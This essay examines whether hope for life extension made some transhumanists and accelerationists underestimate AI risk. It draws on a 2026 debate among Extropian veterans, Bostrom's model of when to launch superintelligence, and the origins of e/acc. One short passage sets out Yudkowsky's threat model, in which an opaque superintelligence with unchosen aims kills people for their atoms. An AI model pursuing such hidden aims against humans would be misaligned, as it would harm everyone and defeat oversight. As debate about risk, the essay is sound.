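# What the transhumanist split over AI risk can show about hope and complacency

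## The transhumanist split and the claim about hope

Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing and death. On 9 January 2026, four of its best-known figures met online to argue about artificial intelligence: the philosopher Max More, the designer Natasha Vita-More, the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. In the late 1990s they all wrote for the same mailing list, where many looked forward to superintelligence, meaning AI far cleverer than any human. Yudkowsky now expects superintelligence to kill everyone if anyone builds it with methods like today's. The other three disagree with him, and to some extent with one another.

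The complacency hypothesis holds that wanting what AI might bring, such as long life, causes people to underestimate its dangers. Transhumanists look like a natural test of it because they were early and open in wanting AI's benefits, and then disagreed about its dangers. Some people take this split as evidence for the hypothesis, and others as evidence against it.

### The mailing list and the debate

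The list belonged to the Extropians, a group of transhumanists around More in California. More and a colleague, Tom Morrow, started *Extropy* magazine in 1988 and founded the Extropy Institute in 1992. "Extropy" is a metaphorical opposite of entropy, and the movement's principles included "dynamic optimism". Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes* traces much of the present argument about AI to this one list. Besides Yudkowsky, its members included Nick Bostrom, who later wrote *Superintelligence*, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind.

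Vita-More (2025), in *AI and Human Change*, announced the January event to a present-day Extropian discussion group as a conversation among "longtime friends with different views". At the event, Yudkowsky argued that nobody can look inside today's language models and tell why they act as they do, so a superintelligence made the same way could have aims that its makers neither chose nor could check. He said it could kill people without hating them, just to use their atoms for something else. He proposed a treaty under which the United States and China would stand ready to bomb data centres in any country that broke the ban.

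More's main reply was about the harm of not building advanced AI, above all the deaths from ageing that it might prevent. He also doubted the prediction itself. According to Stellar Moments' *Four Thinkers, One Question* (2026), an unsigned summary of the video, More asked why many AIs, with different training and under different pressures, would all develop the same hostility to humans, though he did not claim that the risk is zero. He also warned that only an authoritarian world regime could enforce a ban.

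Sandberg stood somewhere between the two. He favoured safety engineers' Swiss cheese model, in which every safeguard has holes but a threat gets through only where the holes in all the layers line up. He conceded that the layers will eventually fail and thought the practical question was whether people can stack enough of them. Vita-More wanted humans to merge with AI and to treat its alignment with human values as a relationship in which both compromise.

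None of the written accounts is neutral. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) was written by a declared partisan of the "hardline pro-AI camp" who missed the live session and worked from the edited video. Vita-More's own page for the event, the Human+ AI Project, describes the discussion as unmoderated and then argues against Yudkowsky, saying that his metaphors turn a possibility into an inevitability. The accounts broadly agree on who held which position, but only the unsigned summary quotes Yudkowsky telling the others that they had "factual predictive differences here, not value differences". The remark matters because the complacency hypothesis is about risk estimates. If the four want the same things and differ only in what they expect, the hypothesis applies to their split, but if they differ in what they would count as a loss, much of the split has nothing to do with it.

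### Who changed and who did not

Yudkowsky began as an enthusiast for the Singularity, the supposed moment when machines cleverer than people begin to transform the world. Around 1998, in a passage that Justen reproduces, he declared that reaching it as fast as possible was "the Interim Meaning of Life". He reasoned that it would end people's suffering. By 2001 he was working on how to design a benevolent AI, under the title "Creating Friendly AI", but he never found an answer that satisfied him. He has described this change in his views himself, and he is now the most prominent of the risk advocates, people who argue publicly that advanced AI may destroy or disempower humanity and that developers should slow down, stop, or make it much safer first.

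Yudkowsky kept his hope for technology even as he came to fear AI. In *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong*, Goertzel recalls that Yudkowsky visited Webmind, a company trying to build human-level AI, in 2000. Yudkowsky urged the team to stop, or failing that to think hard about safety, and on the same visit he showed them a new programming language of his own. In *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities*, a page from If Anyone Builds It that accompanies their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares call themselves "ardent fans of most technology" and write that humanity should build superintelligence someday.

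Other veterans of those years never turned. Goertzel rejects the book's conclusion, and so does Clark (2025), who shared a mailing list with both men in the late 1990s, in *Why Yudkowsky is probably wrong*. More did not turn either, but *A conversation with Max More*, by Prisco, reports that he has grown more cautious about the short term and doubts that current language models will lead to superintelligence or soon solve ageing. These doubts are evidence against calling him a wishful thinker, since a wishful thinker ought to expect the cure sooner. They also give him a reason for calm that doesn't depend on hope, because he thinks the technology Yudkowsky fears most probably won't lead to superintelligence.

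The loudest opponents of the risk advocates today belong to a younger movement, effective accelerationism (e/acc), which arose on Twitter in late 2022. Its members believe that people should develop AI as fast as possible, guided by markets and competition rather than regulators. Its founders, chiefly Guillaume Verdon, who wrote as "Beff Jezos", appeal to a supposed tendency of the universe towards ever more intelligent civilisations that capture ever more energy.

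Writers disagree about whether these accelerationists count as transhumanists. Beff's *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* disclaims any particular allegiance to biological life, "in contrast to transhumanism". In a note reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation, More sees "unacknowledged roots in extropian transhumanism" in the movement and judges it more right than wrong. More's *Extropic Thoughts* dates the note to November 2024.

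### Two opposite readings

The case that hope made the accelerationists complacent has its clearest statement in a blog post by David Wood, who directs a foundation for research on ageing. Wood (2026), in *Removing the pressure to rush*, proposes that "perceived hopelessness about aging materially increases tolerance for AI risk". The mechanism runs in steps:

1. People see decades of ageing research with little to show for it.
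2. They conclude that only a superintelligence could solve the problem in time to save them.
3. Having pinned their hopes there, they feel strong pressure to "turn a blind eye" to arguments that the same machine might kill them.

Wood combines two different claims, that people tolerate a risk and that they underestimate it. Someone who expects to die of old age might knowingly accept a 10% chance of catastrophe, and that estimate might be correct. Only the last step, in which people turn a blind eye to the risk, is about what they believe, so only that step is the complacency hypothesis. Wood calls the whole argument a hypothesis and provides no measurements. The post ends with a request for donations to the foundation's experiments on mice, which, if Wood is right, would make AI safer by making people less desperate.

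Others who hold the view are just as short of data. In a LessWrong discussion, *Focusing on longevity research as a way to avoid the AI*, a defender of the idea that longing for long life drives the AI race conceded "I'm just speculating" and said evidence is extremely hard to get because so few people will admit to wanting to live forever. The charge is often blunter. One participant in an exchange on Haggstrom's newsletter wrote that putting the extinction risk from superintelligence as low as 1%, or even 20%, under anything like present circumstances takes "huge amounts of wishful thinking". As an argument for the complacency hypothesis, this is circular unless we already know that the true risk is higher.

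The contrary reading starts with Yudkowsky, who wanted everything the accelerationists want, and wanted it before they did, but became one of the people most alarmed about AI risk. According to this argument, if hope bred complacency, it should have made him complacent.

Decent evidence supports the premise that risk advocates share the hope. An older VICE article, *The Divide Between People Who Hate and Love Artificial Intelligence*, noted that the people most worried about AI also expect enormous benefits from a friendly superintelligence. Critics with no wish to flatter the risk advocates agree. Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics* complains that Yudkowsky and Soares oppose superintelligence only if it comes soon, and that a "techno-utopian" vision is integral to their book. Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia* says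 that effective altruism, a charitable movement with close ties to the risk advocates, would lie about an inch from accelerationism on a map of ideologies five feet across.

Still, the conclusion does not follow. Smoking causes lung cancer even though many smokers never get it. A cause can push a whole population in one direction while stronger causes move some of its members in the other. Hope may even have lowered Yudkowsky's own risk estimate while his arguments about opaque machines raised it by far more. We cannot observe what his estimate would have been if he had never wanted a Singularity. His 1998 declaration, taken alone, does look complacent. It is also a guess that the two camps are "equally" hopeful. They describe a similar paradise, but they may not want it with the same intensity, or both expect to live to see it.

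People also suspect the opposite bias. If hope can lower a risk estimate, dread can raise one, and perhaps so can the wish to matter, since a person who sees the end coming and might prevent it has about the most important job possible. Vita-More's invitation described "fear, certainty, and slogans" replacing thought, and Beff writes of "fear-mongering". The essay on doomerism, which the Center for Genetics and Society also carries, calls Yudkowsky and Soares apocalypticists and presents Yudkowsky as a prophet whose earlier prophecies failed.

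The part about importance is weaker than it looks, because both camps offer plenty of it. Yudkowsky already had a cosmic mission in 1998, when he wanted AI built quickly. Mindplex's *Sorry Mr. Yudkowsky, we'll build it and everything will be fine* grants that the catastrophe is possible and favours building anyway, as "our cosmic destiny and duty". A motive that fits building and stopping equally well cannot explain why someone chose one over the other. Dread is a better candidate, but people may be frightened because they think the risk is high, in which case the estimate causes the fear. Hope has the same problem, since people who have concluded that AI is fairly safe have more reason to look forward to it.

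### How much one split can prove

A confound is a process other than the supposed cause that would produce the same observation. The accelerationists' dislike of regulators is one example. *Tech Strikes Back*, published in The New Atlantis, describes e/acc as surer of what it opposes than of what it favours, with the field of AI safety among its chief adversaries. Anyone who joined because they distrusted regulation already had a reason to dismiss warnings that end in calls for regulation, whether or not they cared about living to 200. An observer would find high hopes and low risk estimates in the same people, even though hope had not produced the estimates.

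Because there are confounds, the split can fit the complacency hypothesis without being strong evidence for it. The likelihood ratio measures the strength of the evidence. It is the probability of the split if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Multiplying the prior odds of the hypothesis by this ratio gives the updated odds.

Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose that if hope causes complacency, the chance of seeing transhumanists split over AI roughly as they did is 0.8. Suppose that if hope does no such thing, the chance is 0.7, because clever and quarrelsome people with very little data about an unprecedented event will probably fall out over it within 25 years anyway. The ratio is 0.8 / 0.7, or about 1.14. Someone who started undecided, at 50%, should now believe the hypothesis with probability

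(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 0.40 / 0.75 ≈ 0.53.

So although the split was likely under the hypothesis, observing it raises an undecided person's confidence in the hypothesis by only about three percentage points, because the split was almost as likely without complacency. If its probability without complacency had been 0.1 instead of 0.7, the same observation would have raised that person's confidence to 89%. Swapping the 0.8 and the 0.7, as a believer in the contrary reading might, lowers it to 47%, an equally small shift.

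Nobody can determine the true values from the history of a mailing list. Changing the second number to 0.4, for example, gives 67%. The whole dispute over what the split proves is about that second number, which depends on how strong the confounds are, yet people who cite the split on either side rarely mention that number.

More observations of the same kind would help if they were independent. At a ratio of 1.14, it would take 17 independent splits to raise an undecided person's confidence above 90%.

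### From camps to persons

A finding that accelerationists, on average, hope for more from AI and fear less than risk advocates would not show that hopeful people fear less. Suppose three accelerationists rate their hopes at 7, 8 and 9 out of 10 and put the risk of catastrophe at 4%, 5% and 6%, respectively, while three risk advocates rate their hopes at 5, 6 and 7 and put the risk at 45%, 50% and 55%. The accelerationists have a higher average hope (8 against 6) and a lower average risk estimate (5% against 50%), but within each camp, the more hopeful people give higher risk estimates.

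Inferring a pattern among individuals from a pattern among groups is a mistake statisticians call the ecological fallacy. It is easy to make here because the camps have names and spokesmen, while most of their members are not well known. Justen, who sorts the AI world into "tribes", warns that variation within each is high and that a person's tribe does not reveal their exact beliefs. It reveals even less about their motives. Even a solid finding that hope lowers risk estimates in most people would not settle whether it lowered Max More's, and whether his arguments are right does not depend on whether it did.

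Sorting people into two camps also leaves out those who fit neither. In *The rise of AI*, Wood (2023) objected when More wrote as though humanity could only fear advanced AI and try to stop it, or rush to collect the benefits. Wood wants to defeat ageing and also worries a great deal about AI. Sandberg fits neither camp well either. People like them get less attention than Yudkowsky because moderate opinions seldom make anyone famous, so a count of famous transhumanists will show a cleaner split than a count of the whole membership would.

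The famous transhumanists are also poor evidence because they talked to each other. If one persuasive person converts nine friends, the result is ten alarmed people but roughly one independent case. By a standard formula, if the average correlation between two members' views is r, a group of n people provides about as much information about an average as n / (1 + (n − 1)r) people with uncorrelated views. With 20 people and a correlation of 0.5, that is about 1.9 people.

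No one has a figure for r among the Extropians, but it can hardly be small, because they read the same posts for years. Justen recounts that in 2010 Yudkowsky, now the person most identified with stopping AI, helped speed it up by introducing Legg and Demis Hassabis, two of DeepMind's founders, to the investor Peter Thiel, who soon gave them their first major investment. Influence does not always produce agreement, however. Two people who spend 25 years rebutting each other can each end up with more extreme views than they would have reached alone, in which case the argument itself has caused part of the split.

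Apparent replications have the same defect. In *Eliezer Yudkowsky vs Mark Miller*, a recorded debate, the two start from similar premises about superintelligence but disagree about the remedy. Yudkowsky warns of catastrophe unless someone controls it, while Miller wants to spread power widely. Adding this debate to the January debate as a second instance of hopeful people dividing over danger would count Yudkowsky twice.

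## Favouring speed while accepting the risk

The names of the two camps describe what people want done about AI, while the complacency hypothesis is about what they expect from it. A person can be enthusiastic about speed and still think AI is dangerous, just as people agree to operations they know are risky. Their enthusiasm therefore doesn't show that they think the risk is low.

The word "complacent" hides the difference because it covers three states of mind: thinking a catastrophe unlikely, thinking it fairly likely but judging the benefits worth the risk, and having no view because one has never taken an interest in the question. Someone who knowingly accepts a 20% risk may be reckless, and may have no right to accept it on everyone else's behalf, but hope has not made them underestimate it. The same is true of someone who has never thought about the question, because they have made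 no estimate.

### The deaths that delay would cause

The main argument for accepting the risk is that delay causes deaths too. Mindplex reports that in the January debate, More described this as a kind of extinction, because everyone now living is dying of age and AGI (artificial general intelligence, a machine that could do most of what a human mind can) might prevent those deaths. "Extinction" is a stretch, since people who die of old age usually leave others behind. That difference hardly matters to someone who cares mainly about the people now alive, but it is crucial to someone who cares about the future of humanity.

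Wood often hears a blunter version from people who want to end ageing. They grant that a badly aligned superintelligence might cause mass deaths, but compare that risk with a 100% chance of dying of old age if AI makes no major progress. They may also have in mind that each day of delay means about 100,000 more deaths. Their argument depends on the benefit being large enough to justify the risk, however high the risk is estimated to be.

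Risk advocates accept part of this argument. *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, a page that accompanies Yudkowsky and Soares's book, grants that such an AI could cure the diseases of ageing far faster than people could, so that delay "literally costs lives". But it argues that superintelligence would kill "exactly the same people". Yudkowsky and Soares also call "now or never" a false dichotomy, because humanity could do the job properly and have the benefits later, though someone who is 80 may not live to see them. Yudkowsky and More could therefore agree about what a cure is worth and still disagree about how likely a superintelligence is to provide one.

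### Bostrom's calculation

The most detailed version of the argument comes from Bostrom, the former Extropian whose *Superintelligence* made many people worry about AI. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for severe heart disease. The patient may die on the operating table, but will die soon without the operation. By his count, 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes.

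His simplest model is a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. He assumes that the average person has 40 years left. After a successful launch, medicine would hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of roughly 1,400 years. If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching lengthens the average life when

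(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97%. The limit depends heavily on the size of the prize. If superintelligence gave people only 20 extra years, for a total of 60, the limit would be 33%.

The calculation counts only people who already exist, which philosophers call a person-affecting view. In 2003, Bostrom argued that if future generations also count, even a very long delay could be worthwhile if it made extinction less likely. The two papers reach nearly opposite conclusions, mainly because they count different people's lives.

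In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom describes his dismay at the new paper by Bostrom, whom he names among the thinkers who most influenced his own views on AI. He considered whether Bostrom now thought extinction unlikely, or had come to favour replacing humans with machines. He concluded that neither was true, and that Bostrom had judged that the gains outweighed the risk. This is good evidence that a person can argue for speed without lowering their risk estimate, particularly because a critic would have had good reason to point out a lower one.

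Most of the paper is about when to launch. Let p₀ be the risk of launching today, and suppose that safety research reduces it at a steady rate r. Let m₀ and m₁ be people's yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. The waiting time that gives people the most expected years of life is

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)],

or zero if the expression in square brackets is 1 or less. With death rates of 1/40 and 1/1,400, a 20% risk that shrinks by a tenth each year justifies waiting about eight months. A 50% risk shrinking at the same pace justifies 9.4 years.

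In this model, slow progress on safety can be a reason to hurry, because waiting then reduces the risk very little. If safety is not improving at all, the best policy is to launch at once, whether the risk is 1% or 95%. Two people with those estimates could therefore both favour full speed.

Bostrom also varies what people value while keeping the risks the same. In the table below, a 3% discount means that a person values each future year 3% less than the year before it.

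| What the person values | 20% risk, shrinking by a tenth a year | 50% risk, shrinking by a tenth a year | 50% risk, never shrinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| All future years equally | Wait 8 months | Wait 9.4 years | Launch at once |
| Future years at a 3% discount | Wait 2.6 years | Wait 11.3 years | Never launch |
| The same discount, with life after AI twice as good | Launch at once | Wait 6.7 years | Launch at once |
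| The same again, with each extra year adding less | Wait 1.1 years | Wait 8.4 years | Launch at once |

In the last column, everyone believes the risk is 50% and will stay there. A modest preference for the near future changes the entry from "at once" to "never", and expecting a better life afterwards changes it back to "at once".

These waits are too short for most people because the formula gives everyone the same 1-in-40 (2.5%) chance of dying each year. The actual rate is only 0.76% a year, based on 170,000 deaths a day among about 8.2 billion people, since most people's deaths are decades away. With 0.76% in the same formula, the eight-month wait becomes about 11 years, though the true figure would be somewhat lower because today's population will die faster as it ages. People in their early seventies in rich countries have a yearly risk of roughly 2.5%, so the paper's first answer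 suits them much better than it suits students.

Bostrom says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. He sums up its practical upshot as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly until AGI is possible and then perhaps pausing briefly before releasing it, since researchers will learn most about safety once they have the actual system to study. Summaries tend to omit these qualifications. Jack Clark (2026), a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, headed his account in the newsletter *Import AI 445* with "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it".

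The strongest objections to the paper concern its values, not whether Bostrom underestimates the danger. On the forum LessWrong, one reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* argued that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled everything on a slim chance of immortality. Another complained that the paper leaves out fates worse than death, such as permanent servitude to whoever controls the machines. Haggstrom thinks that most people would find the bargain absurd if asked, and that nobody should build superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world. Bostrom replied on LessWrong that he would defend the person-affecting view only as a possible part of the truth about ethics, not as the whole of it.

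### Two people who agree about the risk

A simpler example, with invented numbers, shows how age alone can divide people. Suppose that launching AI now carries a 20% risk of killing everyone and otherwise gives each person 1,000 more years of life. Each person can then expect 0.8 × 1,000 = 800 more years on average. Waiting 20 years would cut the risk to 10%.

Someone with a 90% chance of surviving the wait can expect

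0.9 × (20 + 0.9 × 1,000) = 828 years,

or about 830 with the few years they would have if they died partway through. They should wait. For someone with an 80% chance of surviving, the same sum gives about 740 years, so they should want AI now. They agree that the risk is 20% today and 10% later, yet one of them belongs with the people calling for a delay and the other with the accelerationists.

The dividing line is a survival chance of about 87%. Adult death rates roughly double every eight years, so these two people need only be eight or nine years apart in age. Bostrom likewise concludes, in general terms, that people who are old, sick, poor or miserable have more to gain and less to lose from an early launch than people who are comfortable.

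Caring about someone else can reverse these preferences. Suppose the older person has a grandchild whose life matters to them as much as their own, and the grandchild has a 99% chance of surviving the wait. Waiting is now worth about 740 + 910 = 1,650 years to the grandparent, against 1,600 for launching at once, so the grandparent should prefer to wait. A younger person with an ailing parent could switch the other way. If the parent has only an even chance of surviving 20 years, waiting is worth about 1,295 years to the two of them, while launching at once is still worth 1,600. Bostrom suspects that such attachments roughly cancel out across a population, but they can still change what an individual should prefer, which is another reason why nobody can infer a person's estimate from their stance.

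Selfishness has a similar effect. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity as a whole. He added that people who care only about their own survival have reason to accept an even higher risk. Someone in a great hurry may therefore fully understand the danger, but care less than others about future generations or have less time left.

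### When replacement is not a catastrophe

Some accelerationists would accept an outcome that most people would call a catastrophe. Beff calls himself a "post-humanist" and believes that intelligence will have to move into non-biological forms to reach the stars. He argues that humans would never have existed if each of our ancestor species had feared the species that evolved from it.

This changes what a risk estimate means. Truthdig quotes Verdon, the man behind the Beff pseudonym, as giving an existential catastrophe from AGI "zero or near zero probability". It also quotes him as saying that e/acc aims to minimise the existential risk to "life itself, as a whole". If he was using "existential" in that sense in both remarks, his estimate is compatible with a high chance that machines will replace humans. He may also think that humans are safe, and the two quotations don't settle which he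 meant.

Suppose two people both see a 65% chance that humans flourish, a 30% chance that conscious machines replace humans, and a 5% chance that all intelligent life ends. One regards the machines as worthy heirs and the other doesn't. The first will put the probability of catastrophe at 5% and the second at 35%, so they will look like an optimist and a pessimist even though they expect the same future.

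It is unclear how many accelerationists really hold this view, because much of the description of them comes from their opponents. One commenter on the LessWrong post *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* complained that it spent a lot of time on what Yudkowsky thinks Beff thinks. Not caring what our successors are made of is also different from wanting humans gone. The reviewer in Mindplex calls AIs "our mind children" and hopes for peaceful coexistence with them. According to Truthdig, most transhumanists have no loyalty to biology either, but being replaced by machines that lack consciousness would trouble them.

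Whether the machines would be conscious is a question of fact, so hope could distort the answer. Beff sees no need to worry about unconscious "zombie" intelligences, because he expects evolution to put them at a disadvantage. That prediction matters to the question of delay. *The standard case for delaying AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the usual case for delay is less purely utilitarian than it looks, and that one way to make it purely utilitarian would be to show that AIs will lack morally valuable consciousness. An accelerationist who welcomes successors can therefore estimate the risk of human extinction soberly and still be complacent about whether anyone will be there to enjoy the future.

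### When values bend the estimate

People who want speed for personal reasons also have a motive to judge the danger small. Their values and their estimates of the risk may therefore be connected after all, as Wood suggests when he describes people turning a blind eye. Haggstrom has a similar worry about Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Haggstrom thinks glory and ambition drive Amodei more than commercial incentives do, and fears that Bostrom's paper will strengthen those motives.

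In one respect, the argument from deaths by ageing should make self-deception less tempting, because someone who would accept any risk below 97% has no need to persuade themselves that the risk is 2%. The temptation should be strongest for people whose honest estimate is just above their limit, such as someone who would accept 10% and suspects that the risk is 15%. But it is hard to say in public that one would accept a one-in-five chance of everybody dying. Bostrom notes that people may adjust their stated preferences to suit social norms, and they could easily do the same with their stated estimates. A low public estimate may therefore come from someone who privately accepts a much higher risk.

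One way to help separate these cases would be to find someone who has studied the arguments and thinks a catastrophe improbable, but who has no wish to live to 1,000, no money in AI and no liking for it. Hope for those benefits could not have produced that person's estimate. But one such person would show only that low estimates can arise without such hope. Testing whether values influence estimates would mean comparing many people who know about equally much but differ in what they stand to gain. If those with the most to gain gave lower estimates, that would be evidence of such an influence. If the estimates matched and only the preferred speed differed, those who favoured speed would be accepting a risk that they judge to be as large as others do.

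The known cases match this position only partly. Max More doesn't expect current AI to cure ageing quickly, but he still wants a quick cure. Haggstrom is 58, so by Bostrom's reasoning he has more to gain from haste than a younger person. But he finds acceleration abhorrent, and he thinks AI may well kill him before he is 65.

A better test would change what people stand to gain without changing the evidence about AI. Wood's mouse experiments could do this if they showed that medicine can reverse ageing without superintelligence. But if people became more cautious about AI after such news, that alone would not distinguish between the two explanations, because people with perfectly accurate estimates should also become more patient. In Bostrom's example, a population becomes confident that age-related decline will fall by 90% within five years. Waiting 50 years before launching AGI might then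 make sense, since most people would still be alive to benefit.

Researchers would therefore have to ask the same people, before and after the news, how likely they think a catastrophe is and how soon they want superintelligence. If only the second answer changed, people had been accepting the risk. If their risk estimates also rose, desperation had probably been keeping those estimates low, because rejuvenating a mouse provides no evidence about whether a superintelligence would be safe.

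Someone uninterested in the risk would not want to find out how large it is. In one of Bostrom's models, the people deciding when to launch do not know how dangerous their system is. They start with seven equally likely levels of risk, from 1% to 99%, and run a new test each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth. A system with a 30% risk fails the test 30% of the time. Testing improves the expected outcome because they can launch early after a run of passes and hold back after failures. Anyone who favours speed for the sake of longer lives should therefore want such tests and let the results change the launch date. Truthdig quotes Verdon as saying that people should not "neurotically obsess over fictitious stories" of doom. He may have reached that view after examining the stories, or he may hold it as a reason not to examine them. Asking him which test result would make him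 wait could help show which is true.

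## Who joined each camp and when

A group's average opinion can change without anyone changing their mind, because people join and leave. In the late 1990s, people on the Extropian list were eager for superintelligence, while the circles that later grew up around Yudkowsky are best known for dreading it. A few of the early enthusiasts did split into opposing camps, but most of those who argue about AI today arrived later and by other routes, and some already held the opinions their camp is known for.

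### How an average moves when nobody changes their mind

Suppose a club has 100 members who, on average, put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 20%. Forty of them, averaging 5%, leave. The other 60, averaging 30%, stay, and none of them changes their estimate. Then 40 newcomers arrive, averaging 50%. The club's new average is

(60 × 30 + 40 × 50) / 100 = 38%.

The average has nearly doubled, though nobody has become more worried. Any such change has three parts:

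change in the average = change within people who stay + effect of those who leave + effect of those who join.

Let A₀ and A₁ be the group's average before and after, and let S₀ and S₁ be the averages at the same two times among the people who stay. Then

A₁ − A₀ = (S₁ − S₀) + (S₀ − A₀) + (A₁ − S₁).

In the club, the first part is zero because the people who stayed still average 30%. The departures raised the average by 30 − 20 = 10 points and the arrivals by another 38 − 30 = 8, which accounts for the whole rise of 18 points. S₀ and S₁ cancel on the right-hand side, so the equation holds for any group and any quantity.

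The parts can also change the average in opposite directions. Suppose the average among the 60 who stayed had fallen from 30% to 25%. The club's average would still have risen, to 35%. An outsider who saw only the club's averages before and after would think that membership had frightened people, even though it had reassured those who stayed.

If the 40 people who left start their own club, its average estimate will be 5% and the original club's will be 38%. An observer may well say the community has split in two, yet a survey of all 140 people would give an average of 28.6% both before and after they left. Hope could have lowered some people's estimates years before they joined any club, but the clubs' history can't show whether it did, because it records only where people with different estimates ended up.

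### Where the accelerationists came from

Several writers describe the quarrel over AI as a split within one community. The political scientist Henry Farrell calls it a religious schism, and his *The Singularity is Nigh!* traces both sides to a 1993 essay by the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who predicted superhuman intelligence within about three decades. Émile Torres, a philosopher and former rationalist, calls the conflict between effective altruists and accelerationists "a family dispute", as Dodds reports in *Inside the political split between AI designers that could decide our future*.

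These are reasonable accounts of where the ideas came from, but people can take ideas from the same essay without ever having belonged to the same group. The split works as a test of hope only if the people on both sides started out together, with similar hopes and risk estimates, and then moved apart.

Guillaume Verdon, who wrote as Beff Jezos, doesn't seem to have started out in Yudkowsky's circle. Fortune (2023) describes him as a former quantum computing engineer at Google. He told the podcaster Lex Fridman, in *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*, that he went into theoretical physics to look for a theory of everything and worked on black holes before moving to quantum computing. In a later interview with the physicist Steve Hsu, he said he opened an anonymous Twitter account during the isolation of the pandemic because he felt watched at work and wanted somewhere to think aloud. He met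 his co-founders in live audio discussions on Twitter, and after a long session they wrote the first e/acc post from their notes. He and one co-founder then wrote a fuller manifesto during what he calls his last two weeks of holiday before founding his company, Extropic.

Justen dates e/acc to late 2022, but The New Atlantis quotes a tweet from May of that year in which Beff introduced it. The movement therefore began before ChatGPT's release brought AI risk into the newspapers. Verdon says he was reacting to a general pessimism about technology that he noticed in late 2021 and early 2022. He also told Hsu that when he came to the Bay Area, concern about AI safety was "the only ideology" there. He described it as a newcomer would, as a set of beliefs other people held, and he set out to oppose them.

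Verdon now shares many of the Extropians' hopes. He talks about AI helping people live far longer and about humans merging with machines through implants. His company's name sounds like theirs, and More sees unacknowledged Extropian roots in e/acc. But on the available evidence, Verdon is an outsider who took up transhumanist ideas later, not a former Extropian who moved in the opposite direction from Yudkowsky.

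He has also been frank about how he chose his public position. He believed that Twitter's algorithm rewarded both violent agreement and violent disagreement, which pushed opinion on any subject into two extreme clusters. Whatever his own place between safety and unfettered acceleration, he told Hsu, he needed to take "the antipodal point to the current mode" to create a second cluster. He had earlier told Fridman that he wrote as Beff by making his own thoughts a bit more extreme, although the two identities later merged in his mind. Some of the distance between Beff and the risk advocates is therefore deliberate, and hope doesn't explain all of it.

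The origins of Verdon's co-author are harder to trace. This person writes as "bayeslord" and was still anonymous when Verdon spoke to Fridman. The name alludes to Bayes's theorem, a favourite of the rationalists, the community devoted to clear thinking that formed around Yudkowsky's writing. It might mean that bayeslord had spent time among them, though engineers use the theorem too.

Marc Andreessen, the movement's most powerful supporter, came from software and venture capital. He took up the e/acc label after others had invented it, as did Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator. In June 2023, Andreessen attacked what he called the AI-risk "cult". That October he published a "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", whose list of "patron saints", Farrell notes, begins with Based Beff Jezos. The manifesto argues, much as More does, that slowing AI leads to deaths, and it calls this a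 form of murder. Farrell adds that Andreessen had earlier made more nuanced arguments about engineers' humility and dealing with AI's problems as they arose. Andreessen may therefore have changed his tone, or even his mind, but there is no sign that he did so as a member of a transhumanist community that was splitting.

Some less famous supporters say they joined because e/acc already suited them. Rohan Pandey, an AI research engineer who organised a gathering of about 65 people, told Dodds that he came across the movement in May or June 2023 and found its ethical system "very much in line with" the one he already lived by. This is selection on entry, where groups differ because different people joined them, not because membership changed anyone. Nick Davidov, who invests in AI companies, has little interest in the cosmic part and told Dodds that e/acc is about solving the problems "we have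 at hand, here and now".

Others joined for reasons that have little to do with long life or abundance. According to the LessWrong post *The slow death of the accelerationist*, the movement contained start-up founders, venture capitalists and far-right posters enjoying the attention, who were arguably united by rebellion. In a LessWrong discussion, *What is up with e/acc*, one participant tried to give the best version of a view common among right-leaning supporters. On this account, they think a rogue AI is unlikely to destroy humanity but the political left is likely to capture the AI industry through regulation, and they would gladly double the first risk to halve the second. This is an observer's reconstruction, with no count of how many people hold the view. If this is right about even some of them, those people think the risk from rogue AI is low, but they favour speed because they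 fear capture by the left.

E/acc has no list of members, so nobody can calculate its average opinion, let alone divide the change in that average into three parts. Malcolm Collins, who campaigns for higher birth rates, looked for allies in the movement and found no conferences, meetings or foundations. Verdon told Fridman that polls within e/acc showed a fairly even balance of left and right, but that result only covers politics. Counting attendees at events would not help much either, since the musician Grimes played at an e/acc club night in November 2023 while saying that she deeply disagreed with the movement's ideas.

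The older Extropians who oppose the risk advocates, including More, Goertzel and Clark, have supported advanced AI since before e/acc existed, and nobody recruited them to a new movement. Of them, More comes closest to the accelerationists.

One community did split, but it was small. The much larger conflict that began in 2022 is mostly between people who had never shared a community. It is therefore poor evidence about what hope does to hopeful people, because differences between the camps could have existed before anyone joined them.

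Some people moved between the camps. Asterisk's *Rat Traps* mentions critics who say rationalist blogs lead readers into e/acc, which would make some accelerationists former readers of the other side. The article attributes the danger to open membership, which lets the least representative followers stand for everyone. Verdon told Hsu that former "full doomers" often write to thank him. Neither source gives numbers, and people who thank a movement's founder are not a random sample of his readers.

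### Where the risk advocates came from

The risk advocates also recruited outsiders. Effective altruism took shape in Oxford and first focused on giving money to help the world's poorest people. Justen recounts that Open Philanthropy, the movement's richest funder, was initially very sceptical of AI safety and made AI an official focus only in 2016. Many of the people who came to AI this way had joined a movement about malaria and poverty, and did not necessarily share the transhumanist wish to live for centuries.

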